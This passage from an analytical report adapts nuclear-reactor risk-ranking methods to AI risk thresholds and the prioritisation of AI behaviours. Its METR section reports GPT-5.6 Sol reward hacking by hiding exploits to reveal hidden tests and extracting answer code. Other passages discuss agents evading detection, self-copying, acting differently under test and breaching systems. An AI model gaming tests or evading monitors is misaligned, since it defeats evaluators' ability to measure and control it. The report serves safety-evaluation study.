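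The first term covers two of the four factors in the ransomware model, the number of attackers and their attempts per year. The method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and means of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can put numbers on.
3. Estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that could show how much AI helps.
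5. Ask experts how each factor changes as those indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range of possible harm.

Step 1 produces something close to a scenario in the nuclear sense, with an actor, a starting event and a sequence. Step 5 makes the risk model reusable. Once experts have linked a benchmark score to each factor, a developer can enter a new AI model's score without convening them again. The link could still go out of date if attackers found new ways to use AI.

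The output is a range, which matters because an average can hide the worst cases. A hundred attacks a year that each cause $10 million in damage have the same expected cost, $1 billion, as a 1% chance of a single $100 billion disaster. Most people would want a stricter limit on the disaster, so Murray and colleagues frame their results as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given amount. A regulator could compare that probability directly with a risk threshold.

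Errors in a numerical estimate are also easier to notice. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and recorded losses barely change, its builders know the model needs fixing. They would learn much less from a forecast that losses would rise "significantly". Murray and colleagues concede, however, that they have few data on harm traceable to AI. In biology, the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the risk. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for harms that spread slowly through society, such as job losses.

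The estimates are also too wide to compare firmly with a limit. For the best AI of late 2025, the ransomware estimate ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, so regulators could not have said with confidence whether the risk was below a limit of, say, $500 million.

An invented example shows how the same uncertainty passes into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one additional biological attack per thousand years because of a model, and that 50 novices attempt one every year. The limit on the model's uplift in the laboratory is then:

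largest acceptable rise in laboratory success = 0.001 ÷ (50 × chance that laboratory success leads to an attack)

Nobody knows the chance in the brackets, so the table shows the result for three guesses and the number of people per group a trial would need to detect a rise of that size. The calculation uses the formula from the biological trials and starts from their 6.6% success rate without AI.

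| Chance that laboratory success leads to an attack | Largest acceptable rise | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 percentage points | About 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 percentage points | About 2,750 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 percentage points | About 245,000 |

The acceptable risk is the same in every row, but the capability threshold varies a hundredfold because it depends on a factor that no laboratory trial measures. The threshold in the last row follows from the acceptable risk, but no trial could check it. This is a good reason to let risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold is still useful because it identifies the assumption that matters most, which a developer that simply declares a threshold never has to state.

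### Harm levels in law

Legislators have begun to write amounts of harm into law, and these might seem to offer a ready-made acceptance limit.

| Text | People harmed | Economic damage | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion | A "foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion | An "unreasonable risk" |
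| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | No figure | No figure | Each company sets its own criteria |
| OpenAI's framework, for comparison | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |

The New York figures come from the original bill. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

California's law counts harm from a single incident, and only if the model contributed in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Even so, its harm threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. An incident that killed 500 people and caused $20 billion in damage could qualify as a catastrophe under the California law without being a severe harm under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get the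 most attention, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms.

None of these figures is an acceptance limit, because they define how bad an event must be but not how often it may happen. California's figures determine which risks a large developer must plan for and report on. To turn them into a limit, a regulator would have to add a probability, for example by requiring that the chance of an incident causing more than 50 deaths stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.

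Such a limit would also need a unit. Aviation has the flight-hour and nuclear power has the plant-year, but AI has no obvious equivalent. If ten developers each accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the risks were independent, the public would face a chance of about 1 in 100. The public would face the same risk if one developer released ten models and applied the limit to each separately.

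The EU code requires companies that sign it to define their own measurable tiers of risk. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and companies may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond anything the model has reached. This ensures that a limit exists, but two companies could comply with very different limits.

### Who should set the figure?

For now, developers mostly choose for themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide whether to adopt them, and a board committee oversees the process. There are good reasons to leave the choice to developers. They know their models best, can act within days, as OpenAI did in August, and can replace a test once it stops being informative. OpenAI has retired two older cyber tests because its models had become too good at them, and a regulation that named those tests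 would now be useless.

The same freedom lets a developer drop a limit that has become inconvenient. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework moved autonomous replication from the tracked categories, which have thresholds, to a list of research topics. OpenAI's reason was that the account of how it would cause harm was not mature enough. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the biology tests on which Astra exceeded the limit, because their scores may no longer distinguish between models. Both reasons are plausible, and the research topics still get some attention. But an outsider cannot easily tell a scientific reason from a commercial one when the company that benefits makes the decision.

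Revision can also make the rules stricter. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company began rewriting its framework in August and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards. A company that pays for stricter rules deserves some credit, but the expense also gives it a continuing reason to relax them if a competitor does not follow.

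Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the figure, since the public bears the risk. A regulator can hold every developer to the same figure and consult the public first, as US nuclear regulators did before they adopted the emergency cooling criteria. But regulators can be slow to update a figure. The limits in those criteria were still in force twelve years after the NRC proposed replacements, while an AI benchmark can become obsolete in less than a year.

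A government can also drop its figure suddenly. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a new president revoked the order in January 2025.

Independent panels can also catch one another's mistakes. At the L-Reactor, comparing three panels exposed a rank that came from a faulty computer program. Irregular's tests of Astra served a similar purpose, since they produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which complicates OpenAI's conclusion. But Irregular did not decide Astra's rating, and the outside experts OpenAI surveyed did not decide its biology limits. A panel without legal authority can only advise, and it depends on the developer for access. Expertise in virology or computer security also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many deaths society should risk.

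The choice is probably best divided between a regulator and independent panels. The regulator would set the kind of harm, its size and its acceptable probability. These should go out of date slowly, because a death counts the same whatever technology causes it. The panels would choose the measurable surrogate and its cut-off for each scenario, and would review both when a major new model appeared. Developers would supply the evidence and could challenge the result in public.

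The NRC and its panels divided the choice in a similar way for the gas-cooled reactor, but those panels could draw on decades of research into how fission products escape from fuel. An AI panel would have to connect its surrogate to the regulator's limit using a risk model that nobody has yet checked against real losses, so it would need to publish each cut-off with the assumptions behind it.

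## How does the figure of merit change which AI behaviours rank as important?

Whoever sets the figure of merit indirectly decides which AI behaviours researchers study first. To see how far a different figure can change the ranks, it helps to measure importance as the change in the figure of merit when one phenomenon moves from one end of its plausible range to the other and everything else stays the same. The burnup panel came close to this definition when it ranked phenomena by how much they changed the neutron multiplication factor.

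### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Criminals try to misuse a public chatbot, and a panel estimates the damage as:

yearly harm = attempts × chance the model assists × chance of success × loss

The chance that the model assists depends on its safeguards. The chance of success applies only to assisted attempts, so it represents the model's skill. Each success costs the victims $1 million. The panel thinks there could be 100 to 300 attempts a year, that the model might assist with 1% to 50% of them, and that 5% to 10% of the assisted attempts would succeed.

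The factors multiply, as in the cyber damage models, so the panel can measure each factor's importance by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its highest value to its lowest. This gives ln 50 = 3.91 for safeguards, ln 3 = 1.10 for attempts and ln 2 = 0.69 for skill, so safeguards rank first and skill last.

A ranking in dollars would be less stable because it depends on the starting point. With 200 attempts, a 7% chance of success and a model that assists 10% of the time, moving safeguards across their range changes the harm by $6.9 million, while moving attempts across theirs changes it by $1.4 million. If the model assists half the time, safeguards still change the harm by $6.9 million, but attempts change it by $7 million and rank first.

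Suppose the panel instead chooses the chance of success with a helpful-only model as its figure of merit. Only skill can change this figure, because the model always assists and the figure ignores how many people try. The last two columns of the table turn the same success rate into a capability threshold with a yes-or-no answer.

| Factor | Range | Yearly harm | Success with a helpful-only model | Is success above 0.2? | Is success above 0.08? |
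|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 0.01 to 0.5 | 3.91 | 0 | No effect | No effect |
| Attempts | 100 to 300 | 1.10 | 0 | No effect | No effect |
| Skill | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | No effect | Changes the answer |

With the threshold at 0.2, no factor ranks as important, because even the most skilled model in the range succeeds only 10% of the time. The panel would have nothing to recommend for study, although skill could still double the harm. With the threshold at 0.08, only skill ranks as important.

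A yes-or-no figure can also miss behaviours that matter in combination. If better troubleshooting and better planning each multiply a success rate of 0.05 by 1.6, either one alone raises it to 0.08 and both together raise it to 0.128. If the figure records only whether the success rate passes 0.1, a panel that varied one behaviour at a time would score both as zero.

The quantity a threshold limits matters as much as its yes-or-no form. Suppose a regulator instead limited yearly harm to $5 million, and the starting point was 200 attempts, 10% assistance and 7% success. The weakest safeguards would raise the harm to $7 million. The largest number of attempts would raise it only to $2.1 million, and the greatest skill only to $2 million, so only safeguards would rank as important.

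Even "yearly harm" can mean several things. The formula counts all the harm from attempts that the model assisted, but some of those criminals would have succeeded without its help, and some of the criminals it refused will go ahead anyway. The next table uses the same starting point and an assumed 4% success rate for unassisted attempts.

| What the panel counts | Safeguards | Attempts | Skill |
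|---|---|---|---|
| All harm from assisted attempts | 3.91 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Only the extra harm due to the model | 3.91 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| All harm, with or without the model | 0.31 | 1.10 | 0.12 |

In the middle row, skill moves above attempts because the amount the model adds to the chance of success varies sixfold, from 1 to 6 percentage points. In the bottom row, attempts rank first, and safeguards matter much less because a criminal whom the model refuses still has a 4% chance of success. A police force might reasonably prefer the bottom row, while a developer deciding whether to release a model would probably want the middle one.

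### Importance for the outcome and for the estimate

The first ranking in the example comes entirely from the width of the ranges. A 10% rise in any of the three factors raises the harm by 10%, so safeguards rank first only because the panel gave them a fiftyfold range.

That wide range could describe the safeguards developers are able to build, from strong to weak, in which case a high rank would be a reason to work on safeguards. It could also describe uncertainty about a single product whose safeguards nobody has tested. If tests then showed that the model assists between 9% and 11% of the time, the score for safeguards would fall from 3.91 to 0.20, and they would rank last. They would still protect the public as much as before, because weakening them until the model assisted half the time would multiply the harm by about five.

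Nuclear engineers have separated these two kinds of importance. *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* (2006) describes a two-step method from the University of Maryland. Analysts first use the Analytical Hierarchical Process to rank phenomena by their importance to the flow of heat and water. They then use experiments and the program's predictions to estimate how credible the computer models of the important phenomena are. The researchers demonstrated the method on a large-break loss-of-coolant test at LOFT, an experimental facility.

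A later proposal relies less on expert opinion. Yurko and Buongiorno (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, argue that analysts who want to trace uncertainty through a safety program should rank the processes that dominate the program's own calculation of a given figure of merit. This suits their purpose because a process that barely affects the program's answer cannot add much uncertainty to it. But a process missing from the program would score zero, however much it mattered in a real reactor. The formula for yearly harm has the same limitation. Because it has no term for how victims respond, a ranking based on it would never include their defences.

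An AI panel could record in separate columns how much each behaviour affects the outcome and how much of the uncertainty in the estimate it causes. The panel could then use the first column to identify behaviours worth changing and the second to identify those worth measuring.

### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

A real evaluation shows how much can depend on how one behaviour, reward hacking, is treated. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the test environment instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, here the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

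METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
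|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success would put it far ahead of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. But only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder, so the two larger figures are well beyond what the tests can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

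The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from applying two scoring rules to the same behaviour, so it does not measure the importance of reward hacking. Measuring that would require comparing results with more and less cheating under one rule. The comparison depends on how Sol would have done on the same tasks without cheating, which cannot be determined from METR's figures. The next table gives the two extreme possibilities, inferred from METR's results.

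| Without cheating, Sol would have... | Effect of removing cheating if it counts as failure | Effect of removing cheating if it counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Failed those tasks | None: the horizon stays at 11.3 hours | The horizon falls from over 270 hours to 11.3 |
| Completed those tasks | The horizon rises from 11.3 hours to over 270 | None: the horizon stays above 270 hours |

Reward hacking could rank at the top or score zero whether cheating counts as failure or as success. Removing reward hacking can only raise the measured horizon if cheating counts as failure, and can only lower it if cheating counts as success. Under the first rule, a developer that trained a model to stop cheating might find that the model now reached a capability threshold. A panel should therefore record the direction of each effect as well as its size.

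Discarding the reward-hacked attempts makes reward hacking important mainly for its effect on uncertainty. The top of the interval is 8 times the bottom under the standard rule, but nearly 900 times the bottom after the discards, because they left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

The right rule depends on the scenario. METR's standard rule suits questions about legitimate work, such as whether a model could automate AI research. It works poorly for a scenario in which agents break into other systems to improve their scores, because the exploit is then part of the accident. Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in the following month. But counting every exploit as a success can also mislead, because finding a bug in METR's software does not show that a model could do 270 hours of ordinary programming.

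The amount of cheating is also uncertain. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat, and it can count only the cheating it detects. It says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says it mainly tested Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve. That judgement roughly ranks capability above alignment, but only for that outcome and the current generation of models.

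### Nine behaviours under four figures

The next table extends the comparison to four figures of merit, each with its own scenario:

- **Laboratory steps:** how many steps a novice completes with help from a public chatbot that has its safeguards on.
- **Range steps:** how many steps one agent completes on an undefended cyber range, with its safeguards off and a fixed token budget.
- **New copies:** how many working copies each copy of an agent makes on a network where defenders are searching for them.
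- **Out-of-scope actions:** the share of a developer's internal test runs in which an agent takes a serious action outside its task. The agents share a network, and their cyber safeguards are off.

No published source ranks AI behaviours in this way. The ranks are illustrative judgements, and "low" includes no effect at all.

| Behaviour | Laboratory steps | Range steps | New copies | Out-of-scope actions |
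|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting skill | High: one unsolved problem can stop a beginner | High: one unsolved error can block every later step | High: a copy that won't start doesn't count | Medium: it helps with permitted and forbidden routes alike |
| Long-task competence | Medium: the person keeps track of the plan | High: the attack has dozens of steps | High: copying takes many steps in a row | High: a serious attack takes many steps |
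| Persistence after failure | Low: the person decides when to give up | High: another try may get past an obstacle | High: retries rescue failed steps | High: a model that gives up won't look for a forbidden route |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | High: refusals can end the project at the start | Low: the safeguards are off | Low: nobody has to talk the agent into it | Low: there is no outside attacker |
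| Skill at avoiding detection | Low: nobody is looking for the novice | Low: alarms carry no penalty | High: defenders delete the copies they find | Low: testers record every action |
| Coordination between agents | Low: the novice uses one chatbot | Low: one agent works alone | Medium: copies can warn one another | High: one agent can draw others into an attack |
| Respect for scope | Low: the model only gives advice | Low: the whole range is in scope | High: an agent that keeps to its limits makes no copies | High: the figure measures it directly |
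| Reward hacking | Low: staff check physical samples | Medium: shortcuts may add or remove steps | Low: testers count working copies | High: a forbidden shortcut can itself be a serious action |
| Evaluation awareness | Low: a novice's questions look much the same outside a trial | Medium: the model may hold back | Medium: the model may hold back | High: the model may behave well only in tests |

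No behaviour ranks high under all four figures. Troubleshooting, long-task competence and persistence each rank high under three, and all are forms of general competence. A panel could merge them into "problem-solving", which would rank high under all four but would not help anyone choose an experiment. The gas-cooled reactor panels dealt with this problem by breaking phenomena down, from the whole system to its components and below, to the level at which the regulator needed data and models.

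Resistance to jailbreaks ranks low in the second column because the safeguards are off. If testers switched them on and made an attacker get past them, it would probably rank near the top, even though the figure of merit would still be the number of steps. The differences between columns therefore reflect both the figure of merit and the scenario, as the differences between the L-Reactor's two phases did. The worked example better isolates the effect of the figure of merit.

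Respect for scope ranks high in the last column almost by definition, because the figure of merit there measures that behaviour. A panel would learn more by ranking what makes an agent go beyond its task, such as ambiguous rules, earlier failures or an automatic reply that looks like permission.

Evaluation awareness differs from the other behaviours because a real accident contains no test for the model to recognise. Its ranks mostly reflect how far behaviour in tests might differ from behaviour in real use, so they belong in the uncertainty column. The exception is when a model mistakes a real setting for an exercise, which could affect real people. AISI could not rule out this mistake for Mythos 5 in July 2026.

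### When reactor panels disagreed

The five gas-cooled reactor panels are a useful test of whether experts' rankings change with the figure of merit. The panels studied the same design and shared a main figure, the dose to the public, but chose their own subsidiary figures. The NRC's main report lists 17 groups of similar phenomena that more than one panel evaluated. In some cases the panels broadly agreed, and in others they gave "vastly different ratings".

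Radioactive silver shows most clearly how a rank depends on the figure of merit. At high temperatures, silver-110m escapes through intact fuel coatings by a mechanism that the panels said nobody understood, and it can settle on turbine blades. The fission-product panel rated it high when the figure of merit was the dose to maintenance workers and low when it was releases to the public.

The figure of merit doesn't explain the sharpest disagreement between panels, which was over fouling of the coolant in the reactor cavity cooling system. This system removes heat from outside the reactor vessel, and fouling could make it less effective. The thermal-fluids panel rated fouling high for importance and medium for knowledge, but the materials panel rated it low for importance and high for knowledge. Yet the materials panel's own figure for this system was its ability to remove heat in an emergency,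 which should, if anything, have favoured a high importance rank.

The main report does not explain the difference, so any explanation is a guess. The panels may have had different kinds of fouling in mind, since they rarely consulted one another and the report says it is hard to know whether they were discussing exactly the same phenomena. The materials panel may also have considered fouling less important because it understood the problem well.

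Other differences arose because the panels defined the plant differently. Two panels considered accidents in which molten salt carried heat to the hydrogen factory, but the materials panel left molten salt out because it thought such a design unlikely.

The thermal-fluids panel's detailed tables, which the NRC published separately, show both effects. The panel ranked heat conduction through the core low in normal operation, when flowing helium carries most of the heat away, and high after a loss of circulation. Its concern in both cases was overheated fuel, so the scenario explains the change. Dust in the space around the vessel has a modest effect on the vessel's peak temperature but a negligible effect on the fuel's. The panel ranked it medium for vessel integrity and would presumably have ranked it low for fuel damage.

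Expert ranks did not always match the calculations. Annealing, in which heat partly reverses radiation damage to the graphite, could change the peak fuel temperature by roughly 75 to 100°C, but the panel ranked its importance as medium. The panel ranked the conductivity and annealing of the graphite reflectors as high, although its table cites a sensitivity study in which uncertainty about reflector conductivity had little effect on the peak temperature of either the fuel or the vessel. If the panel had defined importance as the change in peak temperature, it might well have reversed the two ranks.

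The panel and industry observers also saw a problem in how few phenomena ranked low. They suggested that analysts tend to concentrate on phenomena they already think are important, and to rank them high until a validated model shows otherwise. The main report therefore calls for a systematic sensitivity analysis of the main figures of merit. A panel ranking AI behaviours would probably have the same tendency, since most behaviours would be on its list because somebody was already worried about them.

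The figure of merit can even affect ratings of knowledge. Some members of the thermal-fluids panel rated knowledge of core conduction as sufficient for accidents in which conduction had little effect, but lower for accidents in which it mattered. They were judging whether anyone needed to know more, while others were judging how much scientists knew. An AI panel would need to agree on what the knowledge rating means before it started.

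### Combining the rankings

A developer or regulator with several rankings has only one research budget to divide. The simplest way to combine the rankings is to take each behaviour's highest rank under any figure of merit. The L-Reactor group used a similar rule when its panels could not agree, but those panels were ranking phenomena against the same criterion, so the rule protected against a mistake by one of them. Under different figures of merit, a behaviour can have two different ranks that are both correct. Applied to the table of nine behaviours, the rule ranks all nine high, so it does not help divide the budget.

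Weights produce a single order, but the order depends on who chooses them. If high scores 3, medium 2 and low 1, and the four figures of merit have equal weight, troubleshooting and long-task competence share first place with an average of 2.75, while resistance to jailbreaks shares last place with 1.5. If laboratory steps get 70% of the weight and the other figures get 10% each, the same high, medium and low ranks put resistance to jailbreaks second with 2.4, behind troubleshooting with 2.9.

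The averages also assume that the steps from low to medium and from medium to high are equal. Respect for scope ties with evaluation awareness on the 3-2-1 scale with equal weights, but it ranks higher on a 9-3-1 scale. The ranks themselves don't show which scale is right.

Weights would be easier to defend if each figure of merit led to the same kind of harm. A panel could then, for example, multiply each behaviour's effect in a scenario by that scenario's expected deaths. But this requires estimates of harm, and the uncertainty of those estimates is why ranking against laboratory or range steps was attractive.

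The reactor panels' partial solution was a hierarchy of figures of merit. The graphite panel put public dose at the top, followed by three figures for the whole system, such as increased radioactivity in the coolant, and then seven for components, such as the ability to keep the coolant's path open. A panel can rank phenomena against the lower figures while keeping public dose as the main one. But a phenomenon that ranks high against a lower figure may matter little for the main one. For example, the thermal-fluids panel ranked silver high because of releases that affect worker dose, which it placed one level below public dose, but the fission-product panel rated silver low for releases to the public.

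Separate tables lose the least information. The NRC published one volume for each panel and listed the phenomena the panels had in common, so readers could see where the ratings differed and look up the reasons. For AI, each table would also name the scenario, the safeguards and the scoring rule. Without those labels, a reader who saw jailbreak resistance ranked low on an unprotected range might conclude that safeguards don't matter.

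Separate tables for each figure of merit do not determine how to divide the money, but a developer can do that without averaging ranks. It could drop only the behaviours that rank low in every table, then fund work on the most important poorly understood behaviour in each table. If that behaviour were the same in two tables, one experiment might serve both if it measured both figures of merit.
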